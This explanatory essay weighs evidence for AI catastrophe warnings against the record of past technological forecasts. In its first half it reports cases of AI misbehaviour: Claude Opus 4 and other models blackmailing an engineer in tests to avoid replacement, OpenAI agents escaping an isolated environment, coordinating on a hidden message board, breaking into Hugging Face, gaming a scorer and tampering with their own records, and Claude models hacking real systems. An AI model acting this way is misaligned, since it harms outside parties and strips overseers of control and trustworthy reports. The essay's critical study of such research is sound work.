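In May 2025 Anthropic published the results of safety tests on a new model, Claude Opus 4. In one test the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company and could read the company's email. The emails revealed that an engineer was about to replace it with another AI system and was having an affair. The testers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails stated that its replacement shared its values.

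A month later Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in a similar scenario. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some of the others used it far less often.

The BBC's headline in May was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", and TechCrunch's was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". Both outlets explained in their articles, but not in their headlines, that the engineer and the company were fictional and that the testers had left the model almost no other way to avoid replacement.

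Later reports sometimes left out the test conditions. Kommersant's *Anthropic нагоняет страху*, a Russian summary of the risks that Anthropic described to investors in 2026, mentions "behaviour resembling blackmail" by the company's models without referring to a test. A reader could easily conclude that Claude had blackmailed customers. The Japanese headline of ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* (2026) describes a newer Claude model as stopping at nothing, deceiving humans and eliminating rivals. The rival was another AI agent in the same experiment, and Claude Mythos 5 had shut it down.

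Anthropic's post about the 16 models was more careful about the facts than about the wording. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints Anthropic's statement that it knew of no such harmful acts in real use, whether by its own models or anyone else's. But Anthropic also wrote that the acts came from "deliberate strategic reasoning" and not from confusion or error, which is much harder to establish than the acts themselves.

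### Chimps, horses and language models

The most thorough criticism of such research came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI for dangers. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) examines studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its makers did not intend. It compares these studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

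A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers and the press were thrilled. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped that his own chimp, Nim, would one day interpret for wild chimps. He recorded every exchange between Nim and its trainers, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without noticing. Nim's longest sequence, of 16 signs, was a jumble of requests for an orange. Terrace's results ended most of the funding for such research.

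Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on scheming. Much of the evidence consists of striking anecdotes. In the best known, GPT-4 pretended to be a blind person so that a hired worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. People who retell the story seldom add that a researcher suggested hiring the worker and did the web browsing because the model couldn't.

Summerfield and colleagues also found that many studies lacked a proper comparison. In one, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. The researchers warned governments about AI that hides its abilities, but the models may simply have been following instructions. In another study, researchers reported that models cheated at chess, but they counted some unexpected moves as cheating when those moves may just have been bad. Summerfield and colleagues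 accept the finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

Experimenters often give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down. When the model wavers, they report that it resists being switched off. One suggestion is to test whether this behavior seems threatening because of the scenario. A model might waver just as much when given conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend, and that would not be considered dangerous.

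They object to mental vocabulary because words such as "pretend" and "willing" assume a stable character behind the behaviour. A language model can play many parts, and playing one convincingly doesn't show how it behaves otherwise, just as playing a gangster convincingly doesn't show how an actor behaves at home.

Several of these objections apply to the blackmail experiment. Its designers acknowledged in their supplementary material that they had closed off other ways for the model to meet its goal and put it under strong pressure. The 96% blackmail rate is also easy to misread because it comes from repeated runs of one story, not from a sample of the situations that an AI assistant meets at work.

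One of Anthropic's results counts against the simplest version of the explanation that the model was only acting. When testers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test, it resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was a test. A model that was only playing along with an obvious fiction should have blackmailed more often when it wrote that it was in a test. But Anthropic did not randomly assign which runs would seem real to the model, so something else about those runs may have led it both to write that the situation was real and to resort to blackmail.

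Summerfield and colleagues want better evidence about scheming because they take the danger seriously. They do not claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models.

### What one case can prove

Defenders of these experiments reply that one case is enough to show that a behavior is possible. One paper describes a model that traded shares on an insider tip and then lied about it. The paper calls this single example an "existence proof" and draws no conclusion about how often such behavior would happen. Similarly, if a company claims that its safety training prevents blackmail, a single case of its model blackmailing someone disproves the claim, however strange the test scenario. That case would not show how often the model would resort to blackmail in ordinary use.

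A single case can prove that a behavior is possible only if it is an example of that behavior. If a researcher supplied the idea of hiring a worker, the GPT-4 anecdote does not prove that a model could think of the plan and carry it out. A single case also doesn't show how often models will misbehave when nobody has set them up to do it, which is the question that matters most for forecasts.

Researchers need controls to find out why models misbehave, and some have used them. When Anthropic removed both the goal conflict and the threat of replacement in its test of 16 models, the blackmail almost disappeared. The models were therefore responding to those pressures rather than misbehaving at random. This doesn't rule out acting, since a model playing a role could also take the threat as a cue to play a villain. A better control would keep the threat but give the model an honest way to avoid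 replacement.

In a stronger comparison from August 2026, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its own training tasks, in all of which it had seen reward hacking or judged it possible. Reward hacking means earning a high score through a loophole instead of doing the job. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* (2026) reports that the model then tried in simulations to escape its test environment, attack other organisations' systems and alter its own scoring. The same model before this training did nothing comparable, and neither did Anthropic's released models.

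The training is the likely cause, since the two versions of the model differed only in that. The tasks were real, and Anthropic had found reward hacking, broken tasks or configuration errors in more than 10% of the training environments it was using. But it trained this model on an unusually high concentration of the flawed environments and observed the results in simulations, so the experiment doesn't measure how common the misbehaviour is in ordinary models.

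### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been measuring their hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they gained control of parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and copied some private data and code.

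OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it puts on its products to measure the models' full capabilities. One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

Journalists chose very different headlines for the incident. Kahn and Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that the models had done it "in order to cheat on an evaluation". Claims Journal's headline, *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026), makes the same event sound like an accident. OpenAI did not intend it, but the later investigation showed that the agents' actions were hardly accidental. At first, nobody outside the two companies could check what had happened. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, Forlini (2026) described growing pressure on OpenAI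 to publish more.

OpenAI then let in three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI. After six days of work at OpenAI's offices, they reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, even though they wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

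Many of these agents had an impossible assignment, because an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs in the test cannot be hacked in the way the instructions require. The agents looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer instead, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had at first described the aim as stealing the answers. Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions, apparently to deceive the scorer rather than to hide from people. OpenAI had never installed the check they were trying to defeat.

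Wijk and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their work. OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The records were so long that the researchers left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any.

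Some of the criticism by Summerfield and colleagues does not apply to this incident. Nobody wrote a story to lead the agents towards Hugging Face, the victim was real, and the investigators could count how many agents took part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. However, that figure covers only agents that had already found the board, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands.

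The incident also shows that the ability to hack carries over from tests to real systems, as OpenAI itself concluded. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the agents were in a hacking test with their safeguards off, and many had been given an impossible task.

### Two readings of the same week

Catastrophists see the break-in as a small version of what they fear. OpenAI wanted agents that would solve the tasks by the permitted route. Instead, the agents tried to pass the test by any route and recruited one another to do so, despite prohibitions in their instructions. More capable agents that behaved similarly could do much more damage before anyone noticed.

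The failed repairs are the best support for this reading. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had been leaving one another messages since May. On 27 June an alarm alerted staff to the hacking test, but those on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal system, and closed the gaps they found. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to communicate and reach the internet. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

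A sceptic can explain most of these facts without assuming that AI has a general tendency towards catastrophe. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and an unintended message board was available during part of that training. It then gave the model impossible tasks, removed the safeguards and isolated it poorly. The agents behaved much as one would expect given that training and setup. They showed no sign of seeking power for its own sake, and Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion and stopped it.

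Blaming the set-up helps explain why the break-in happened there and why the agents chose that target, but it doesn't explain as well why hundreds of agents carried on after writing that the attack was outside their task. It is also only limited reassurance, because companies will keep making set-up mistakes.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a complaint by the AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic told Congress these incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from the claim. By the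 end of August, Anthropic's analysts also blamed the models, which they suspected of recklessness and a habit of explaining away signs that the systems were real.

On both readings, the incident happened because the agents pursued a score instead of the task. It therefore supports the claim that training can give models aims their developers did not intend, but it does not show that those aims would be fatal. The two camps disagree about whether repairs will keep up as models improve. The events of July 2026 are some evidence against the optimistic answer, though a few weeks at one company can't settle the question.

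### Proving that a model is safe

No number of good test runs can prove that an AI system never misbehaves, although a single bad run is an existence proof that it can. Testers who have seen only good runs can conclude only that misbehaviour is rarer than some limit, which depends on how many runs they have watched.

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions in a hacking test in ways that affected real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. Even if it had happened in none of the 43 runs, the true rate could still have been as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that a model misbehaves less than once in a million runs, testers would need about three million runs without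 misbehaviour.

Those runs would also have to resemble the situations that matter. Anthropic first searched for break-ins in about 141,000 test records in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents, or one for every 47,000 records. It later searched 481 million records of many kinds and found only the four incidents it already knew about. Neither ratio contradicts the institute's 21%. In most of the records, Claude probably never had a real system to attack, so they are weak evidence of what it does when it has one.

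Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It supports this with eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all their behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that if it had, the company's precautions would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Because that last claim is modest, the case depends heavily on the models being either weak or well aligned. Even so, the company had raised its rating of the risk from "very low" in February to "low".

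In October three METR researchers assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

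The review was light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. They complained that Anthropic had not done enough to show that the models weren't misaligned, but they did not find that the models were. Summerfield and colleagues made the same kind of complaint about people who claimed to have found scheming. A headline writer could truthfully have reported either that METR thought the risk was low or that it found the safety case inadequate, and thezvi's heading included both.

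Good behaviour in tests is especially hard to interpret when a model may recognise that it is being tested. The blackmail figures suggest that Claude Opus 4 behaved better in runs where it had identified a test. If so, clean results can make a model look safer than it is, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its report. One way to measure the problem is to train a model to misbehave in secret and see whether auditors can find the misbehaviour without being told what it is.

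If a safety case depends mainly on a model's limited ability, Anthropic also has to make it again for each stronger model. Anthropic acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

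## The record of past forecasts of technological disaster

Tests can show how existing AI systems behave, but most warnings of catastrophe concern systems that nobody has built. Another way to judge these warnings is to ask how earlier forecasts of technological disaster turned out. Sceptics often cite failed predictions of famine, or the year-2000 computer problem, as evidence that such forecasts are always wrong. The record is more mixed than that:

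| Warning | Date | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol will slowly poison the public | 1925 | The disaster came |
| Hundreds of millions will starve in the 1970s | 1968 | False alarm |
| Economic growth will end in collapse within a century | 1972 | Still open |
| Gases from spray cans will destroy ozone | 1974 | Some damage came, and action averted the rest |
| Computers will fail on 1 January 2000 | 1993 | Repairs averted many failures, but the wider collapse was probably a false alarm |
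| Deepfakes will disrupt the 2024 elections | 2023–24 | False alarm for 2024, still open for later elections |

### Famine and the price of metals

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes. He based this on measured population growth. The world had about 3.5 billion people, and at the growth rate then, that number would double in roughly 35 years. India and other poor countries already relied on imported grain.

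Ehrlich was nearly right about population growth, since world population reached seven billion in 2011, but he was wrong about its consequences. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed millions of people in the 1970s, not the hundreds of millions he had predicted. Farmers planted new high-yield wheat and rice, used more fertiliser and irrigation, and increased food production faster than the population grew. Many of the plant breeders were also worried about hunger, so this could be seen as a disaster averted. Ehrlich's forecast was still wrong, because he had said that no programme could prevent the famines.

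In 2009 Paul and Anne Ehrlich defended the general message of *The Population Bomb* but regretted its scenarios, which critics had treated as predictions. However, the claim about hundreds of millions of deaths was a plain prediction on the book's first page, not part of a scenario.

The economist Julian Simon thought that people would respond to scarcity by finding new supplies and substitutes. He offered to bet on the price of any resource at any later date, according to Donella Meadows, a co-author of *The Limits to Growth*. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chrome, nickel, tin and tungsten, and worked out how much of each $200 would buy in 1980. The bet ran from September 1980 to September 1990 (Marketplace, 2025). Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more at the end, after inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less.

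Ehrlich lost and sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, which implies a 58% fall in the price of the $1,000 basket of five metals. Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *Luck or insight?*, put the real fall at 36%, so the two calculations must have used different prices or corrected differently for inflation.

Simon's win doesn't prove much by itself, because metal prices don't measure hunger. The result also depended on the decade. According to Econlib, the data scientist Hannah Ritchie found that Ehrlich would have won in some decades and that prices were much the same in 2022 as in 1900. Kirchner calculates in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* that Simon would have been ahead for the first 99 years of a bet made in 1900, but that by 2024 only copper and nickel were cheaper than at the start. The long record still counts against Ehrlich's reasoning, because the world's population grew about fivefold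 over that period without making these metals much more expensive.

Ehrlich and Simon never agreed on a second bet. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed betting on 15 measures, including global temperature and carbon dioxide levels. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. A bet could not settle their disagreement about what would count as things getting worse.

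### *The Limits to Growth*

In 1972 Meadows and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published forecasts from World3, a computer model of population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources. In the model, industry uses up the resources that are easiest to extract, so extraction takes more and more capital and leaves less for factories and farms. Meadows and her colleagues concluded that if trends continued, growth would end within 100 years, probably in a sudden decline of both population and industry. In other runs, people limited growth deliberately and avoided the collapse.

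In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 essay in Palladium, Ben Landau-Taylor treats the book as a failed prophecy. He points out that food, metals and fossil fuels are far more abundant now than in 1972. This is a fair objection to one of the book's tables, which led many readers to conclude that oil would run out in about 20 years. That estimate assumed that consumption would keep growing and that companies would find no more oil, but they found a great deal. The objection doesn't refute the main forecast, which has until 2072 to come true.

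In 2008 the Australian physicist Graham Turner compared the model with data for the 30 years to 2000 and found that they were closest to its standard run, which ends in collapse. In 2021 the sustainability researcher Gaya Herrington found that the data best matched two other runs. One assumes twice the resources of the standard run and ends in collapse caused by pollution, while the other assumes rapid technological progress and ends in a milder decline.

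These comparisons support the warning less than they seem to. Herrington's two best-fitting runs are similar until about 2020, so decades of agreement with the data can't show which is right, or whether growth will stop at all. *AI 2027* has the same problem. In both of Herrington's runs, growth stops by about the early 2030s, so data from the next ten years will test them much better than data from the last fifty.

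### Leaded petrol and the ozone layer

In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded petrol would poison people so gradually that nearly everyone would be using it before the public noticed. Doctors had long known that lead was toxic, and several workers had died making the additive. Its manufacturers replied that nobody had shown that exhaust fumes harmed the public, and American officials let them keep selling it. Researchers later linked lead in the blood to lower intelligence in children and heart disease in adults. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* describes the case in one chapter, and most of its other chapters also cover warnings that governments ignored.

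Governments acted in time to prevent most of the harm from ozone loss. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Their evidence was laboratory chemistry and calculation, since nobody had yet observed any ozone loss.

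Scientists expected the ozone layer to thin slowly over many decades. In 1985 a British team reported that more than a third of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, which nobody had forecast. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later and then phased out CFCs. Scientists in a 2022 United Nations assessment expected ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level by about 2066. NASA scientists simulated a world without the treaty and found that two-thirds of the planet's ozone would be gone by 2065.

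That simulation is also a forecast, but good evidence supports it. Scientists saw the damage begin, measured the chlorine responsible, and watched the chlorine decline after the ban. Landau-Taylor cites the replacement of CFCs as an example of industry solving its own problems, although companies replaced them largely because governments required it.

### The year-2000 repairs

Early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. The consultant Peter de Jager brought the problem to wide attention in 1993 with his article "Doomsday 2000". Some later writers predicted long power cuts and social breakdown.

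The evidence for the year 2000 bug was excellent because the fault was visible in the code. Some systems failed early. In the mid-1990s, a Michigan grocer's tills crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, by common estimates, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. One of the more serious failures was in Sheffield, where a hospital computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for about 150 pregnant women.

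When the New Year passed quietly, many people concluded that the Y2K problem had been a hoax. But one would expect a quiet New Year whether the repairs had worked or had never been needed. Thorough repairs looked unnecessary because they left few failures for people to see. A warning can turn out false because people acted on it, and the person who gave it may then be blamed for the cost.

Separating the two explanations requires knowing what happened to systems that nobody repaired. Sceptics point out that Italy and Russia spent relatively little and had few serious failures. This is useful evidence, but those countries relied less on computers than the United States did, and they benefited from repairs that software companies made for all their customers. Engineers also set the clocks forward on unrepaired systems and watched some of them fail.

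Those tests prove that many of the faults were real, but not that the failures would have spread until power grids and banks collapsed. The experience of Italy and Russia suggests that they would not have. The repairs probably prevented many expensive errors, but the predictions of social breakdown were probably a false alarm. AI companies can collect the same kind of evidence by testing a model with and without a safeguard. If they test only the protected version, nobody will be able to tell whether the safeguard was necessary.

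### The deepfake elections of 2024

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or sound recording made with AI. In January 2024, *Deepfake 2024* (Painter, 2024) predicted that election deepfakes would "almost certainly accelerate" that year. Others made much stronger claims, such as a 2023 prediction of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" quoted in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025). The forecasters had good evidence that AI could make convincing fakes cheaply, but little evidence that the fakes would reach many voters or change their minds.

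Painter was right, since Simon and Altay think there was probably more AI content than in any earlier election. But it made up a small part of the misinformation that they found others had counted:

| Place | What researchers or fact-checkers examined | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Items checked by professional fact-checkers | 1.9% |
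| United States | Examples of election misinformation | About 6% |
| Meta's platforms, worldwide | Fact-checked election misinformation | Under 1% |

Another team found only 16 viral cases during the British general election, and 11 in the European Union and French elections combined.

IPIE (2025), an international panel of researchers, seems to contradict these figures. It found AI incidents in 80% of the 50 countries that held competitive elections in 2024, and classed 69% of the incidents as harmful. But a single incident was enough to put a country in the 80%. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) lists 215 incidents, or about four per country. The panel also collected the incidents from news reports, which are more likely to cover a malicious fake than a harmless one.

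In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in *Wired* magazine's database. In half of them, nobody was trying to deceive voters. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a copy of his own voice. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each of the 39 deceptive fakes would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make without AI. They argue that people mostly accept misinformation because it fits what they already believe, so a more convincing fake has little extra effect.

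All these counts miss fakes that nobody noticed. *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, 2026) collected 231 deepfakes around the American election, mainly from an existing database, fact-checkers and news alerts. Of these, 149 appeared on six days in August. A collection like this shows when known fakes appeared, but not how many fakes there were in total or how they affected votes. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong effects on the elections, but not subtle ones.

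In the most troubling case, a fake recording in which the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote spread widely two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, which he lost. But many Slovaks already distrusted their institutions and sympathised with Russia, so the recording may have made no difference.

As with the year-2000 problem, precautions may deserve some of the credit. Tuquero (2024), in *'Not the AI election'*, reports that 16 American states passed laws on AI in elections, that regulators banned AI voices in automated calls, and that OpenAI barred political campaigns from using its products. The political scientist Daniel Schiff told Tuquero that this attention mattered. However, people who wanted to mislead voters mostly used the many other methods that these rules did not cover, which suggests that the forecasters had overestimated the demand for AI fakes. Comparing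 states with and without such laws would be a better test.

The predicted flood of AI-generated political content came two years later, as campaign advertising in the 2026 midterms. In late 2025, WPSU's *Voters to face unprecedented levels of AI-generated misinformation in 2026* (2025) reported that observers expected far more realistic AI images of political opponents in the coming elections. Campaigns then spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 cycle, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). This is probably an undercount. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that its researchers found such advertisements through news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing.

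In NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), strategists said the ads had not swayed voters. More than 90% of the money behind the ads supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Those losses are weak evidence that the ads failed, because candidates lose for many reasons. Many of the ads were also obviously fake, such as one that showed leading left-wing politicians hiding in a Trojan horse, so they are a poor test of the fear that voters will be unable to tell what is real. The strategists expect much more convincing ads by 2028.

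### How often are alarms false?

Two reviews of large numbers of past warnings reached opposite conclusions. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 study for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics had accused governments of regulating a harmless activity. They found only four false alarms, counting a case only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and scientists were later at least 67% confident that the risk did not exist.

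| Finding | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The science was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Governments had not regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

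Some warnings that had been called false alarms turned out to be right, including the one about the destruction of the ozone layer. Of the four that really were false alarms, the swine flu warning did the most damage. After 12 soldiers at an American army base fell ill with a new strain in 1976, the government set out to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people were vaccinated, and some of them died as a result.

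Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between", but their sample can't establish that. They found the cases by searching for accusations of overregulation, and most came from a few books by critics of such rules. The sample is useful for checking the critics' claims, which were usually wrong or premature. But nobody knows how many warnings there were in total, so the four false alarms among the 88 cases can't be used to calculate how often warnings prove false.

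The strict definition also keeps the number of false alarms low. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false and frightened many parents, but Hansen and Tickner don't count it because no government restricted the vaccine. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, the number could rise from four to 36.

Landau-Taylor argues in Palladium that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". Since the First World War, he writes, people have expected bombers, nuclear fallout, overpopulation, pollution and global warming to end civilisation, and now they expect AI to do it. In his account, intellectuals first describe something that would be fatal in an extreme form. Some of them then tell a vivid story in which it happens within a decade or two, and activists and journalists drop the caveats. After 20 or 30 years without an apocalypse, people lose interest,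 usually even though no one has refuted the original argument.

This describes part of the AI debate well, including the September 2026 headlines that left out Evan Hubinger's caveat. But Landau-Taylor chose his own examples, and he counts a warning as correct only if civilisation ends. By that standard, leaded petrol would not count as a disaster, and the British politicians who warned in 1932 that bombers would wipe out European civilisation were wrong, though he credits some people of that period with foreseeing the bombing of cities.

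The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different kinds of warning. Hansen and Tickner looked at limited health and environmental hazards, most of them measurable, while Landau-Taylor looked at predictions of total collapse. Warnings that a product is harmful have often been right, whereas predictions that civilisation is about to end have so far been wrong. Warnings about AI include both kinds, so how credible the record makes them seem depends largely on which past warnings they are compared with.

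### A record that only survivors can read

A record of failed predictions of extinction has a further weakness, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. Suppose that many civilisations each invent ten technologies, and each technology has a 10% chance of killing everyone. About 35% of the civilisations (0.9^10) would survive all ten, and their historians would find that every warning of extinction had been wrong. Historians in a civilisation with ten harmless technologies would find the same record.

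Philosophers disagree about whether these historians should treat their own survival as evidence. If they should, a historian who began undecided should be 74% confident that the technologies were harmless, because survival is about 2.9 times as likely with harmless technologies as with dangerous ones. If they should not, the historian should remain at 50%. Either way, a perfect record of survival does not justify near-certainty that the next technology is safe.

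This argument applies only to forecasts of extinction. If hundreds of millions of people had starved in the 1970s, plenty of others would have been left to write about it. The same is true of computer failures and stolen elections, so sceptics can fairly count the forecasts of all three as failures. The argument makes the absence of past extinctions less reassuring, but it gives no reason to think that the risk from AI is high.

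Near misses are more informative than the absence of a catastrophe, because people survive to study them. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false. Such incidents are evidence that a nuclear war could have started by accident, even though none did. For AI, the break-in at Hugging Face is more useful evidence than the fact that no AI system has yet killed everyone.

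### What the forecasters got wrong

The most common error was to project a danger forward while assuming that people would behave as before. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, so miners open poorer deposits and manufacturers look for substitutes. Telephone companies, for instance, replaced much of their copper cable with glass fibre. Ehrlich made a similar mistake about farmers, and so did those who expected voters to believe whatever they saw.

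Forecasts of mass unemployment or AI-assisted crime are open to the same objection, since workers can change jobs and companies can improve their security. The objection is weaker against a sudden loss of control. People had years to adapt to scarce metals and thinning ozone, with prices or measurements to guide them. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper, whereas METR estimates that the length of task AI can complete now doubles every 3.6 months. Unlike a metal shortage, AI agents can also work around measures taken against them. OpenAI's agents found a new way onto the internet within days of staff closing the old one.

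Another error was to treat an accurate trend as proof of its consequences. Ehrlich had good figures for population but hardly any for how farmers would respond. Likewise, METR's measurements of AI progress don't by themselves support a prediction of extinction.

Forecasters have also tended to date disasters too early. This is a stronger reason to doubt claims that AI could kill everyone by 2030 than claims that it might do so eventually. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by giving no date, but that also makes their prediction harder to disprove.

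People who dismissed warnings also made errors. Hansen and Tickner found that critics often mistook a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety, as the makers of leaded petrol did in 1925. The evidence that leaded petrol was harmful took decades to collect, partly because the harm was slow and the industry paid for most of the early research.

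## Optimist and sceptical claims held to the same standards

People who reject warnings of catastrophe make forecasts too. Optimists predict cures and wealth, and sceptics predict that AI will spread slowly or run into limits. The same four questions about precision, evidence, falsifiability and track record apply to their forecasts.

### Cures, wealth and dates

Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, is the best-known statement of the optimist view. Andreessen describes AI as a universal problem solver and lists "existential risk" and the precautionary principle among the enemies of progress. He also claims that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and calls them a form of murder.

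Andreessen sets no date for any of AI's benefits. His claim that slowing AI leads to deaths can be tested for a single medical tool, because a trial can show how many deaths the tool prevents, and anyone can then work out how many more people would die if it were delayed by a month. But he applies the claim to any slowing of AI, including a pause on models that no hospital uses. Nobody can observe what would have happened without that pause, so his claim is open to the same charge of unfalsifiability that critics make against Yudkowsky and Soares.

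Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have given rough dates for theirs:

| Forecast | Made in | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is possible in "a few thousand days" (Altman) | September 2024 | Open; 3,000 days end in December 2032 |
| AI smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields could arrive as early as 2026 (Amodei) | October 2024 | Strongest case in mathematics, unsettled in most other fields |
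| Such AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 (Amodei) | October 2024 | Open; the period starts only when that AI exists |
| AI will write 90% of code in three to six months (Amodei) | March 2025 | Late; in June 2026 Anthropic put the share of its own new code at more than 80% |
| 2026 will probably bring systems that can work out new insights (Altman) | June 2025 | Correct |
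| 2027 may bring robots that can do tasks in the real world (Altman) | June 2025 | Open |

Altman's forecast about new insights is the clearest success. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026. Amodei was right about the direction of programming, but the date he predicted was too early, even for his own company.

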